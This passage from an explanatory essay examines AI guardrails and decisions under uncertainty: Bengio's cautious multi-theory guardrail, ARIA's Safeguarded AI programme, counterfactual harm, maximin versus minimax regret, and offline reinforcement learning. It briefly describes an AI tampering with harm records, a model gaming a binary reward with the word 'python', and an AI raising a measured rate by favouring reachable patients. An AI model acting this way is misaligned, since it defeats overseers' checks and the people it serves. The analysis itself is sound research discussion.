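The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 2%. If the clinic blocks anything above 10%, a guardrail that uses the average would allow the drug, but one that considers all three theories would block it because of the third.

Bengio and colleagues decide which theories to consider by ranking them from most to least probable and choosing a cutoff c. The guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least c times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, the guardrail drops the third theory and allows the drug when c = 0.05, but keeps the theory and blocks the drug when c = 0.005.

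They prove that if the cutoff c is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. The real risk of an action is then never higher than the guardrail's estimate. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, c must be below 0.00005. The designer has to assume some minimum for the starting probability. If the true theory was never on the list, no cutoff gives the guarantee.

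Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and an explosion ended the game if the reward was too high. With a very low risk cutoff, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With a cutoff close to 1, the agent exploded often. Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk very well, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

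The proposal also has a central identification problem. One theory may predict when harm *occurs* and another when someone *records* it. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, however much is collected. If the recording system later fails, or an AI tampers with it, the wrong theory will fit the data better. A cautious enough guardrail would still be considering both theories before the first failure, so it could block the tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

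According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio is now developing this approach under the name Scientist AI at LawZero, which he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system with no goals of its own that forecasts the consequences of actions other AI systems propose. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), people define the harmful event in ordinary language, and the guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted risk too far above the risk of withholding it. The threshold needs separate analysis when withholding is itself dangerous, as it often would be in the clinic, where a patient with chest pain could die for lack of advice.

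### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was going to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple led the programme at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

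By May 2026 the plan had changed considerably. Nora Ammann explains in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also cancelled the second phase of work on systems that combine software with physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the programme's first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, events had also falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme will end in late 2027.

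ARIA gives speed and urgency as its reasons, and the revised plan may well be the better use of the money. Formal proof has already worked in security. An earlier US programme showed that formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, among them a helicopter. But the change also moved ARIA's programme towards problems that are relatively easy to specify precisely. It leaves the harder part of the original proposal, guarantees about AI acting in the wider world, mostly undemonstrated. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its priorities and acknowledges that reliable world models are still hard to build.

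### Does a proof only move the difficulty?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model and a specification "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather researchers spent their time examining the possible threats directly. He criticizes a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, because biologists don't understand nearly enough to write such a proof. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson also doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats soon.

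*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, argues that a specification can rule out particular dangerous states in a particular setting without capturing everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, suggest DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much easier to specify than "safe for humans", and it could prevent a catastrophe, though it would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to exclude. The reply also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so people can inspect them.

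This answer is good for narrow dangers but poor for broad ones. A reader of the reply asked how anyone could build a reliable model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allowed for every conceivable human reaction would be safe to rely on, but it would probably prevent the AI from saying anything. Ammann herself accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people examine these.

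Simpler guardrails have similar limits. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends fixed rules that make it impossible for an AI agent to break particular requirements, but leaves open whether existing rules cover the requirements that arise in practice. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can always determine which outputs are forbidden. No such algorithm exists for some precisely defined policies, so any guardrail for one of them must let some forbidden outputs through or block some permitted ones.

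### A limit or a goal

In Guaranteed Safe AI, checkability mainly serves to limit what a system may do, whereas with verifiable rewards it defines what the system learns to pursue. The clinic could set a checkable limit, such as forbidding dangerous drug combinations, and still choose between A and B by which one leaves more people well after a year. If both versions meet the limit, it does not favour either. But if approval becomes the goal, the clinic chooses on approval alone and picks A.

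Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification to be something a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. A rule against dangerous combinations meets this requirement, but a system that maximizes approval can still gain by raising its rating from 85% to 86%. They also warn that a proxy for harm may be reliable in normal situations but fail when a system optimizes it. A maximum score is not enough to prevent this, since the reward in Egashira's experiment was either 0 or 1 and the model still learned to earn it with the word "python".

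Limits can also be exploited, because a system that pursues some other goal may benefit from finding a dangerous action that the guardrail wrongly allows. Bengio and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A system can satisfy most limits by doing nothing, so a limit can prevent certain harms without making the AI useful.

The case for guarantees therefore supports adding checkable limits, but it gives no reason to abandon a goal that people can't measure well. Verifiable rewards make training faster and cheaper, which is a strong reason to choose checkable goals only where passing the check is close to what people want. Neither argument justifies the clinic's rule against ranges wider than 0.20, because the rule doesn't forbid any harmful advice and it replaces "well after a year" with approval without any evidence that the two are correlated.

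## Which goals cannot be measured even by a perfect experiment?

With enough effort, the clinic could find every patient who missed the follow-up call. Suppose it does, and 60% of A's patients and 90% of B's turn out to be well. The clinic now knows exactly how well each version meets the goal "well after a year". But before switching everyone from A to B, a doctor who takes "do no harm" seriously will also want to know whether anyone would fall ill who would have stayed well with A. The clinic can't tell this even from complete records, because they would look the same whether the switch harmed nobody or 10 patients in every hundred.

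Harm here means leaving someone worse off than they would have been otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe this as the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, ethics and law. Harm is easy to define and most people care about it, but in general even a perfect experiment cannot measure how often it happens.

### Four kinds of patient

For example, researchers might test a new treatment in an ideal trial, with random assignment, a vast number of patients and no missing outcomes. They find that 60% of patients survive without the treatment and 70% survive with it.

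Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and these define four groups of patients. The trial doesn't show how large the groups are, because it reveals only one outcome per patient. Each of the last three columns below gives a different set of sizes that fits the results exactly.

| Group | Without treatment | With treatment | Least harm | Outcomes unrelated | Most harm |
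|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | survive | survive | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Saved | die | survive | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| Harmed | survive | die | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Die either way | die | die | 30% | 12% | 0% |

To find the limits, let h be the share harmed. The 60% who survive without treatment are the harmed and those who survive either way, so 0.60 − h survive either way. The 70% who survive with treatment are the saved and those who survive either way, so the saved make up 0.70 − (0.60 − h) = 0.10 + h. The remaining 0.30 − h die either way. None of these shares can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.30.

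If p₀ is the survival rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the same reasoning gives

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these bounds are sharp when researchers know nothing else about the patients. In his example, a company tests two versions of a website, and half the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users click and stopped the other half from clicking. An average effect of zero is therefore no evidence that a change is harmless.

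Recording more about patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the trial into two equal halves. In one half, 90% survive without treatment and 95% with it, so at most 5% can be harmed. In the other, 30% survive without treatment and 45% with it, so at most 30% can be harmed. The overall limit falls from 30% to 17.5%. With a different test, treatment might lower survival from 80% to 60% in one half and raise it from 40% to 80% in the other. Treating everyone would harm at least 10% of all patients, and doctors would have a good reason to treat only the second half.

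Kallus also proves that the range shrinks to a single value only when, for every type of patient that the records distinguish and for whom the choice between the options matters, the outcome under at least one option is certain. Medical records are very rarely that informative.

### The weight of a death caused

Uncertainty about h would not matter if a death caused by the treatment counted the same as a death the treatment could have prevented. Suppose instead that a doctor counts each death caused as L times a life saved. The value of treating everyone, per patient, is then

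(0.10 + h) − L × h = 0.10 − (L − 1) × h

When L = 1, h drops out of the formula, and the treatment is worth 10 lives per hundred patients whatever the sizes of the four groups. When L is larger, the worst case is h = 0.30, which makes the treatment's value per patient 0.10 − 0.30 × (L − 1). The treatment is certain to be worthwhile only if this is positive, which requires L to be below 4/3.

This threshold is low enough that a doctor who thinks killing a patient is only 1.5 times as bad as failing to save one can't tell from even a perfect trial whether the treatment is worthwhile. With L = 2, the treatment is worthwhile if it harms fewer than 10% of patients, but the trial leaves anything from 0 to 30% possible. No value of L makes the treatment certain to be a mistake, because it might harm nobody.

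### Which goals a trial can measure

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out which goals avoid this problem. They express a goal as a *loss*, a number that is higher for worse results, and allow it to depend on what would have happened under the options nobody chose. A loss is *additive* if it has the form

loss(d; y) = w(y) + ω₀(d, y₀) + ω₁(d, y₁) + …

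Here d is the chosen option, y₀ is the outcome under option 0, y₁ is the outcome under option 1, and y is the full list of potential outcomes. Each ω term depends on the decision and one potential outcome. The term w can depend on several outcomes but not on the decision, so it cancels when someone compares two options.

Their theorem assumes *ignorable* treatment assignment, which means that there are no unobserved confounders and that every type of patient had some chance of getting each option. Under that assumption, the difference in expected loss between any two policies is identified if and only if the loss is additive. (To identify the expected loss itself, and not only differences, it must also be possible to write the loss without w.)

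One direction is simple. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a trial reveals the average of anything that involves a single potential outcome. The table above shows why the other direction holds for two options. Each extra percentage point in the harmed group comes with an extra point in the saved group and one point fewer in each of the other two, and the trial's results stay the same. The trial can therefore settle the value of treating only if these changes cancel out:

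value for saved + value for harmed = value for those who survive either way + value for those who die either way

For the doctor, the left side is 1 − L and the right side is 0, so they are equal only when L = 1. Li and Pearl had already found that a condition of this kind, which *Unit Selection* (2022) calls "gain equality", is enough to give an exact answer. Koch and Imai show that it is also necessary and extend the result to any number of options and outcomes.

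They propose that decision makers use only additive losses, and they supply a procedure for checking whether a loss is additive before anyone collects data. This is a more careful version of the clinic's rule against wide ranges, because it excludes as little as possible while still allowing an exact answer, and what it excludes is clear.

### What additive losses keep and what they give up

Additive losses can still include some kinds of regret. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release a defendant, release them under supervision, or detain them. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. This regret depends on the decision and one potential outcome, so it is additive. But the judge may also want an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two potential outcomes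 for the same person, and no trial can measure how often it would apply.

With three options, such as release, supervision and detention, regret can lead to decisions that an ordinary loss, based only on the result of the chosen option, can't reproduce. Suppose a crime adds 10 to the loss, detention adds 1, and detaining someone for whom supervision would have been enough adds a regret of 4. If 60% of a group of defendants would commit no crime when released, releasing them gives an average loss of 4. Detention prevents all crime, so its average loss is 1 + 4 × 0.90 = 4.6 if supervision would have been enough for 90% of them, and 1 + 4 × 0.65 = 3.6 if it would have been enough for 65%. Detention is worse than release in the first case and better in the second, although release and detention each have the same results in both cases.

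With only two options this can't happen. Suppose a doctor counts a death as 1 and adds a regret of 0.5 whenever the patient would have survived under the other option. The number of a patient's potential outcomes in which they survive (0, 1 or 2) is the same whatever the doctor chooses, so penalizing survival under the other option is equivalent to rewarding survival under the chosen one. In the trial, the average loss is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60 for treating and 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.75 for not treating. The difference of 0.15 is 1.5 times the difference in survival rates, so the regret gives survival more weight but doesn't change which option is better. Koch and Imai prove that, with two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss.

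Additivity therefore rules out exactly the extra weight on harm. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, state this restriction as an axiom, the "irrelevance of counterfactual correlation". Someone who accepts it may care about outcomes under the options not chosen, but not about how outcomes under different options are combined in the same person. In the table, they must be indifferent between the column in which the treatment kills nobody who would have lived and the column in which it kills 30 in every hundred. A doctor who believes in "do no harm" would prefer the first column.

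If that doctor sets L to 1 to make the goal measurable, the exact answer is to treat everyone. Judged by the original weight of 2, treating everyone could gain 10 lives per hundred patients or lose the equivalent of 20. The doctor could add a fixed penalty for treating, which is additive, but it would be the same whether the treatment harms nobody or 30% of patients.

Assuming that a treatment never harms anyone can also make the loss additive, because the harmed group is then empty. Koch and Imai show that every loss has an additive form when outcomes are either good or bad and the options can be ordered so that a later one never does worse than an earlier one. This assumption may be reasonable for an extra reminder to take a medicine, for example. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a treatment does harm, because it rules out harm from the start.

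### Keeping the goal and accepting a range

Another approach keeps the extra weight on harm and works with bounds. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, compare each policy with a benchmark and choose the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

The recommendation depends heavily on the benchmark. With a benchmark of treating nobody, the rule recommends the treatment in the example only when L is at most 4/3. If the benchmark is the best policy possible with full knowledge of the four groups, the rule is minimax regret. Treating could then fall short of the benchmark by 0.30 × (L − 1) − 0.10 and not treating by 0.10, so the rule recommends treatment up to L = 5/3. With a benchmark of treating everyone, the rule recommends treatment whatever L is, because leaving patients untreated might lead to 10 more deaths per hundred. Ben-Michael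 and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, and found that the recommendations varied substantially with both the benchmark and the weight on harm. Koch and colleagues reasonably object that bounds can fail to produce a recommendation, especially when there are many options.

Li and Pearl also bound the goal, but they combine trials with records of what people choose for themselves. Their *Unit Selection with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the method to more than two treatments and outcomes. *Probabilities of Causation* (2022) examines how much the added records help. They can help a lot because patients may know something about themselves that researchers didn't record.

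Suppose that outside the trial half the patients choose the treatment and all of them survive, while 90% of those who refuse it survive. The trial found 70% survival when treatment was assigned at random, so only 40% of the refusers would survive if treated. Among the refusers, then, treatment would lower survival from 90% to 40% and harm between 50% and 60%. It would harm none of the people who choose it, since they all survive. The range for the whole population shrinks from 0–30% to 25–30%, and for a doctor with L = 2 treating everyone is now clearly wrong. (The better policy is to let patients choose, since 95% of them survive that way.)

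Richens and colleagues take a third approach, which is to assume a causal model detailed enough to give an exact figure for harm. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% recover. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% recover again. But half of the people whom the second treatment kills would have survived untreated, so it harms 10% of patients and the first harms none. Their proposed objective subtracts a penalty for expected harm:

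adjusted utility = utility − λ × harm

The parameter λ sets how strongly the AI avoids harm, compared with a default such as giving no treatment. Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of the paper's examples, an AI manages an investment with an uncertain return and finds a trade that is certain to add $10. An AI that penalizes risk never makes the trade, and may shrink or cancel the investment instead, because it counts ordinary market losses against itself. An AI that penalizes harm never reduces the expected return.

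Richens and colleagues also consider objectives that depend only on actions and their actual results, which include most rewards used to train AI. They prove that if the user cares about outcomes, then for any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the AI needlessly harmful, even if it were retrained afterwards. Needlessly harmful means that another action would have served the user at least as well with less harm. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is. An AI using their proposed remedy would also depend on assumptions in its causal model that experiments may be unable to test. For example, they calculate from data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole that a lower dose would reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. This calculation assumes that the random part of a patient's symptoms would be the same at every dose, which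 the trials can't test because each patient has only one result.

### Do the four groups exist?

Some statisticians think counterfactual harm should not guide decisions at all. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do real damage. They think a doctor should care about the outcome that actually happens and choose the treatment with the best expected result. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with a definition that uses only what experiments can identify. By that definition, the treatment in the trial is harmful only if patients, or some recognizable kind of patient, do worse on average with it. They also object that nobody has direct evidence that the four groups exist.

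This last objection is serious, because the groups assume that each patient's fate under each option is already settled. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show what can go wrong with an example in which a person must fire either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun at themselves. Each gun has one bullet and a freshly spun cylinder, so changing from six chambers to seven lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. But if the results of the two spins are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that the person would die with the first gun and live with the second, and a 5/42 chance of the reverse. Someone who counts a death caused by the change as twice a life saved would value the change at 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, and so would keep the six-chamber gun even though it is more likely to kill them.

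Gelman and Mikhaeil compare this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The usual antidote fails for the 1/6 of people with one genetic condition, and a new one fails for the 1/7 with another. The probabilities are the same, but switching antidotes kills particular people whom the old one would have saved, which makes reluctance to switch easier to understand. For roulette, they propose first calculating the chance of survival with each gun and then applying the extra weight, which gives 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84 in favour of the safer gun.

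The trial in the table has the same ambiguity. Perhaps every patient has a 60% chance of surviving without treatment and a 70% chance with it, and luck decides the rest. Then the treatment improves everyone's chances, and it would be odd to withhold it for fear of harm. Or perhaps an unknown trait decides who lives, and the treatment kills up to 30% of all patients, who would have recovered without it. The trial can't distinguish these cases. If a trait is responsible, a test for it may one day show which patients the treatment would help and which it would harm. In the snakebite example, doctors who could test for both conditions would lose only the 1 patient in 42 who has both.

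*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise that keeps statements about what would have happened but drops the assumption that everything is determined in advance. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) doubt that much is at stake, arguing in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that people who use counterfactual harm and people who reject it will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. That may be so, but the doctor with L = 2 wants to withhold a treatment that raises average survival, which is controversial. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes the rule favoured by Mueller and Pearl, who defend counterfactual harm, as generalizing the ordinary rule by adding a weight on harm. Dawid and Senn can set that weight to zero, but the two sides disagree about whether zero is the right weight.

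### Is it consistent to care about harm?

Another objection is that harm-averse preferences can go round in circles. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which the second is less harmful than the first and the third less harmful than the second, yet the third is more harmful than the first. Koch and colleagues reproduce the figures, with health on a scale from 1 to 6:

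| Treatment | Possible results |
|---|---|
| First | 1 (probability 1/6) or 4 (5/6) |
| Second | 2 (1/2) or 5 (1/2) |
| Third | 3 (5/6) or 6 (1/6) |

If a patient's results under the three treatments are independent, the second beats the first with probability 7/12, the third beats the second with probability 7/12, and the first beats the third with probability 25/36. A doctor who always switched to the treatment more likely to give the better result would never stop switching. The average result is 3.5 for all three, so a doctor who maximized the average would be indifferent among them.

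Koch and colleagues reply that the circle comes from comparing the treatments two at a time. Choosing the second treatment over the first differs from choosing it over the third, so the preferences don't contradict each other. They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of rational choice to decisions described together with all their potential outcomes. The axioms require that a person can compare any two prospects, that preferences don't form cycles, and that neither mixing two prospects with the same third one nor changing probabilities by a small enough amount reverses their order. Koch and colleagues prove that a person satisfies all four exactly when they maximize the expected value of some utility over decisions and potential outcomes. That utility can include a weight on harm. If the doctor evaluates all three treatments together with a single utility, each gets one number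 and no circle is possible, although the order of two treatments may then depend on what the third would have done.

They also dispute the lesson of the roulette example. They apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between release and cash bail, where bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge who is wary of state coercion might reasonably decide against bail. This fairly illustrates that a weight can be absurd in one setting and sensible in another, though the judge could reach the same decision by counting bail itself as a harm, which is an ordinary loss that a trial can measure. They also show that Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is ambiguous, because two ways of writing the same utility lead to opposite recommendations once probabilities replace definite outcomes. This is a defect in the remedy, but it doesn't make the six-chamber gun a better choice.

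Satisfying the axioms shows only that a person's preferences are consistent, and someone who prefers the deadlier gun can satisfy them too. Koch and colleagues accept this, and argue that statisticians should not prescribe which utilities people adopt. The doctor can use their axiom to decide whether to use an additive loss. Using one changes the goal unless the person is truly indifferent between the columns of the table.

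## Does choosing the best guaranteed result favour what is already measured?

A clinic that cares only about how many patients are well after a year, and gives no extra weight to harm, must choose between version A, with a success rate of 0.54 to 0.64, and version B, with 0.36 to 0.96. Two approaches sound cautious: the clinic can refuse to use any goal with a wide range, or it can keep the goal and choose the version with the better guaranteed result. Both lead to A, more because of the clinic's records than because of its patients' health.

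### Keeping only the goals with narrow ranges

Approval ratings meet the clinic's limit of 0.20, and "well after a year" does not, because too many of its outcomes are missing. The limit does not depend on how much anyone cares about the outcome. Patients are also easier to reach on the day of the advice than a year later, so the limit will tend to favour immediate results.

Taking importance into account can make the rule worse, because more important outcomes get longer scales, which widen their ranges. Suppose the clinic values a patient's survival at 100 points and a short wait at 1 point, and has survival data for 99% of patients but waiting times for only 70%. The range is then 1 point for survival and 0.3 points for waiting. A limit of 0.5 points would admit waiting times and reject survival, although the clinic knows much more about survival. If the clinic scores both outcomes from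 0 to 1 instead, survival passes, but only because the rule no longer accounts for importance.

Narrow ranges do protect the clinic from large mistakes. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest loss the ranges allow differs from the loss a choice really causes by at most the width of the chosen option's range plus the widest range among the other options. This protection covers only mistakes about the goal that has the narrow ranges, such as approval.

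The width of a range also doesn't show whether a goal can settle the choice. If A's success rate were between 0.10 and 0.20, B would certainly be better, despite its 60-point range. A clinic that limited width would have discarded the goal even though it settled the choice.

### The best guaranteed result

Maximin leaves the goal unchanged and chooses the option with the best worst-case result. With no assumptions about the missing patients, that option is A, whose worst possible result is 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the other option.

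An option's guaranteed rate is the share of all its patients whom the clinic has recorded as being well. If the clinic had reached 90% of B's patients, and 90% of those had still been well, B's guaranteed rate would have been 0.81. With only 40% reached, the rate could not have exceeded 0.40 even if all of those patients had been well, so B was certain to lose to A whatever its results were.

If developers trained an AI to raise the guaranteed rate, it could do so as much by persuading a healthy patient to answer the follow-up call as by making a sick patient well. Some of this persuasion would be welcome, because better follow-up gives the clinic real information. But helping patients who never answer would not raise the rate, so the AI could raise it more by saving its effort for those who do.

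Maximin also ignores the upper end of every range, so a clinic using it would choose A even if B's rate were between 0.53 and 1. Hruza and colleagues point out that the rule often fails to select treatments with high potential but wider bounds, and *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls it "intentionally ultra-conservative".

The choice of A depends on how bad the doctors think the missing patients' results could be. If they accept that the missing patients' success rate is within 0.2 of the recorded patients' rate, the guaranteed rates become 0.58 for A and 0.78 for B, and maximin favours B. A credible assumption can make up for missing records, so the bias towards measured options is largest when the clinic assumes nothing about the missing patients.

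### Other rules, same ranges

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. It compares options by their *regret*, which is how far each falls short of the best option in a given case.

If the clinic chooses A, its regret is largest when A's rate is 0.54 and B's is 0.96, a shortfall of 0.42. If it chooses B, its regret is largest when A's rate is 0.64 and B's is 0.36, a shortfall of 0.28. The rule therefore selects B. Manski prefers this rule because an option whose largest regret is small is close to the best one whatever the truth is, whereas maximin ranks options only by their worst possible results.

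The clinic could also average over each range. If it treats every value as equally likely, the averages are 0.59 for A and 0.66 for B.

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guaranteed result (maximin) | 0.54 | 0.36 | A |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.42 | 0.28 | B |
| Best average over the range | 0.59 | 0.66 | B |
| Best possible result | 0.64 | 0.96 | B |

The goal and the ranges are the same in every row, so the clinic's choice depends on the rule it uses. In this example, only maximin leads it to A, the version it has measured better. Calculating bounds therefore doesn't by itself favour that version.

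Minimax regret has weaknesses too. With two options and no link between their missing patients, it favours B exactly when the midpoint of B's range is higher than A's. The clinic is in effect assuming that half of its missing patients are well, which is the kind of arbitrary guess people often use minimax regret to avoid. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the midpoint in its own minimax-regret policy.

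The clinic can reduce its largest regret by using both versions. Suppose it gives B to a randomly chosen share δ of its patients. If B is better by 0.42, the clinic loses that amount on everyone who got A, so its regret is 0.42 × (1 − δ). If A is better by 0.28, its regret is 0.28 × δ. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

δ = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.60

With 60% of patients on B, the largest regret is 0.168, compared with 0.28 if everyone gets B. Manski compares splitting patients this way to an investor spreading money across different investments. Maximin never leads to a split here, because moving any patient from A to B lowers the guaranteed rate.

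Adding a third option can reverse the choice between A and B. For any number of options, Hruza and colleagues calculate an option's largest regret as the highest upper bound among the others minus its own lower bound. Suppose the clinic also considers an untested version C, with a range from 0 to 1. The largest regrets become 0.46 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.96 for C, so the clinic switches from B to A without learning anything new about either. Because C's upper bound is 1, the largest regret for A or B is 1 minus its own lower bound, and the one with the higher lower bound is preferred, as in maximin. A developer using minimax regret to choose from a long list that includes untested versions could therefore still end up with the version it has measured most thoroughly.

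Splitting the patients among all three versions avoids the switch, but gives A to 8% of them, B to 55% and C to about 37%. Few doctors would try an untested version on more than a third of their patients. The clinic could reasonably require some evidence before adding a version to the list.

Minimax regret can also give the data very little influence. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews cases in which the effect an experiment measures may differ from the effect that matters for the decision. When the possible difference is small, the choice follows the experiment's result. When it is larger, the choice is random but weighted towards that result, and when it is large enough, the experiment has no effect on the choice.

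Some researchers choose maximin partly because it is easier to compute than minimax regret. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) deals with treatments that a doctor adjusts over time. Researchers can find the maximin plan by working backwards from the last decision. This method doesn't work for minimax regret, because each plan's score depends on the results of every other plan. The reason is understandable, but it means that ease of calculation partly determines how cautious the treatment will be.

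### What the clinic stops learning

A clinic that uses maximin gives everyone A, so it gets no new patients on B. More B patients would not narrow B's range by themselves, but they would give the clinic people to trace. Its staff will naturally work on following up A's patients instead. If they reach 95% of them, and 60% of those reached are still well, A's range narrows to 0.57–0.62. A's guaranteed rate has then risen by three points, putting B further behind, although nobody is healthier.

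A clinic that splits its patients can keep learning about both versions. Manski proposes *adaptive diversification*, which means recalculating the split in each period from what is known by then, assuming that each new group of patients responds like the last. Suppose in the second year the clinic reaches 70% of B's patients and finds 80% of them well. B's range becomes 0.56–0.86, and if A's range hasn't changed, the share of patients who should get B rises from 60% to 80%. Even maximin now favours B, by 0.56 to 0.54. If instead only 56% of the B patients reached are well, B's range is about 0.39–0.69, and its share falls to 38%.

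Manski reports that people readily accept this kind of diversification for investments but find it controversial for medical treatment, because similar patients receive different care. He answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, although they end up with different ones. His rule also doesn't give today's patients worse prospects for the sake of later ones, since each split is chosen for the people it applies to, and learning from the results is a side benefit. A doctor with a single patient can't split treatments this way, but a company that runs an AI for thousands of people can easily assign them to different versions.

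### Learning from a fixed record

Many AI systems face the clinic's problem throughout their training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the results, but in *offline* reinforcement learning it has only a fixed record of past decisions, usually because trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. The record may contain a lot about some actions and nothing about others.

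*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains why the two settings call for opposite attitudes to uncertainty. A system that can experiment benefits from optimism, because a high estimate for an unfamiliar action encourages it to try the action and find out. A system that can't experiment would simply go on choosing the unfamiliar action with no chance to correct its mistake. Designers therefore make offline systems *pessimistic* by subtracting a penalty that grows with uncertainty:

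cautious value = estimated value − penalty for uncertainty

The resulting system avoids actions with little data behind them, even if their true value might be high.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows how this caution helps. A system that picks the action with the highest estimate can end up with one that did well by luck in a handful of trials. If it instead picks the action with the highest lower bound, its shortfall from the best action is at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound. This is because the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's. The guarantee is strong when the record covers the best action well, but it allows a very large shortfall if the best action was never recorded.

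In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested that situation with two options. The data covered only one of them, which paid off half the time. They trained a group of models on these data, and the models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen option as for the familiar one. When the penalty for these differences was large enough, the system always chose the familiar option, however good the other one was.

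Ni and colleagues compared this with a system that had no penalty and aimed for the best average result across the models. That system briefly tried the unseen option, then stayed with whichever option did better. It lost a little when the unseen option was worse and gained much more when it was better. Over 100 rounds, for example, ten tries of an option that never succeeds would lose about five successes, while always using an option that always succeeds would gain about fifty.

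They then built a full algorithm on this principle and tested it on 33 standard datasets. It performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods overall and set new records on seven datasets. It did best when the data came from poor decisions, where copying past behaviour is least attractive. The results show that learning from a fixed record doesn't require pessimism. But these were mostly simulated control tasks, where a bad try did little harm, so pessimism could still be the right choice where bad tries hurt people.

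### Changing a policy only when the change is safe

A related approach adopts a new policy only if it is very likely to be better than the one already in use. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed a version called high-confidence policy improvement. In 2019 they described a broader family of *Seldonian* algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designer specifies some behaviour to avoid and the highest acceptable probability of producing it. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a candidate solution and the rest to test it, and returns no solution if the candidate fails.

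*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies the idea person by person. When the best choice for a person is uncertain, its algorithm can leave that choice to the existing policy. The algorithm adopted a policy worse than the existing one in at most 5% of more than 2,000 simulated runs.

Such methods favour the policy already in use. B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −0.28 to +0.42, so the clinic can't show that either is better and keeps whichever it already uses. The existing policy is often also the best-measured one, because using it produces the data.

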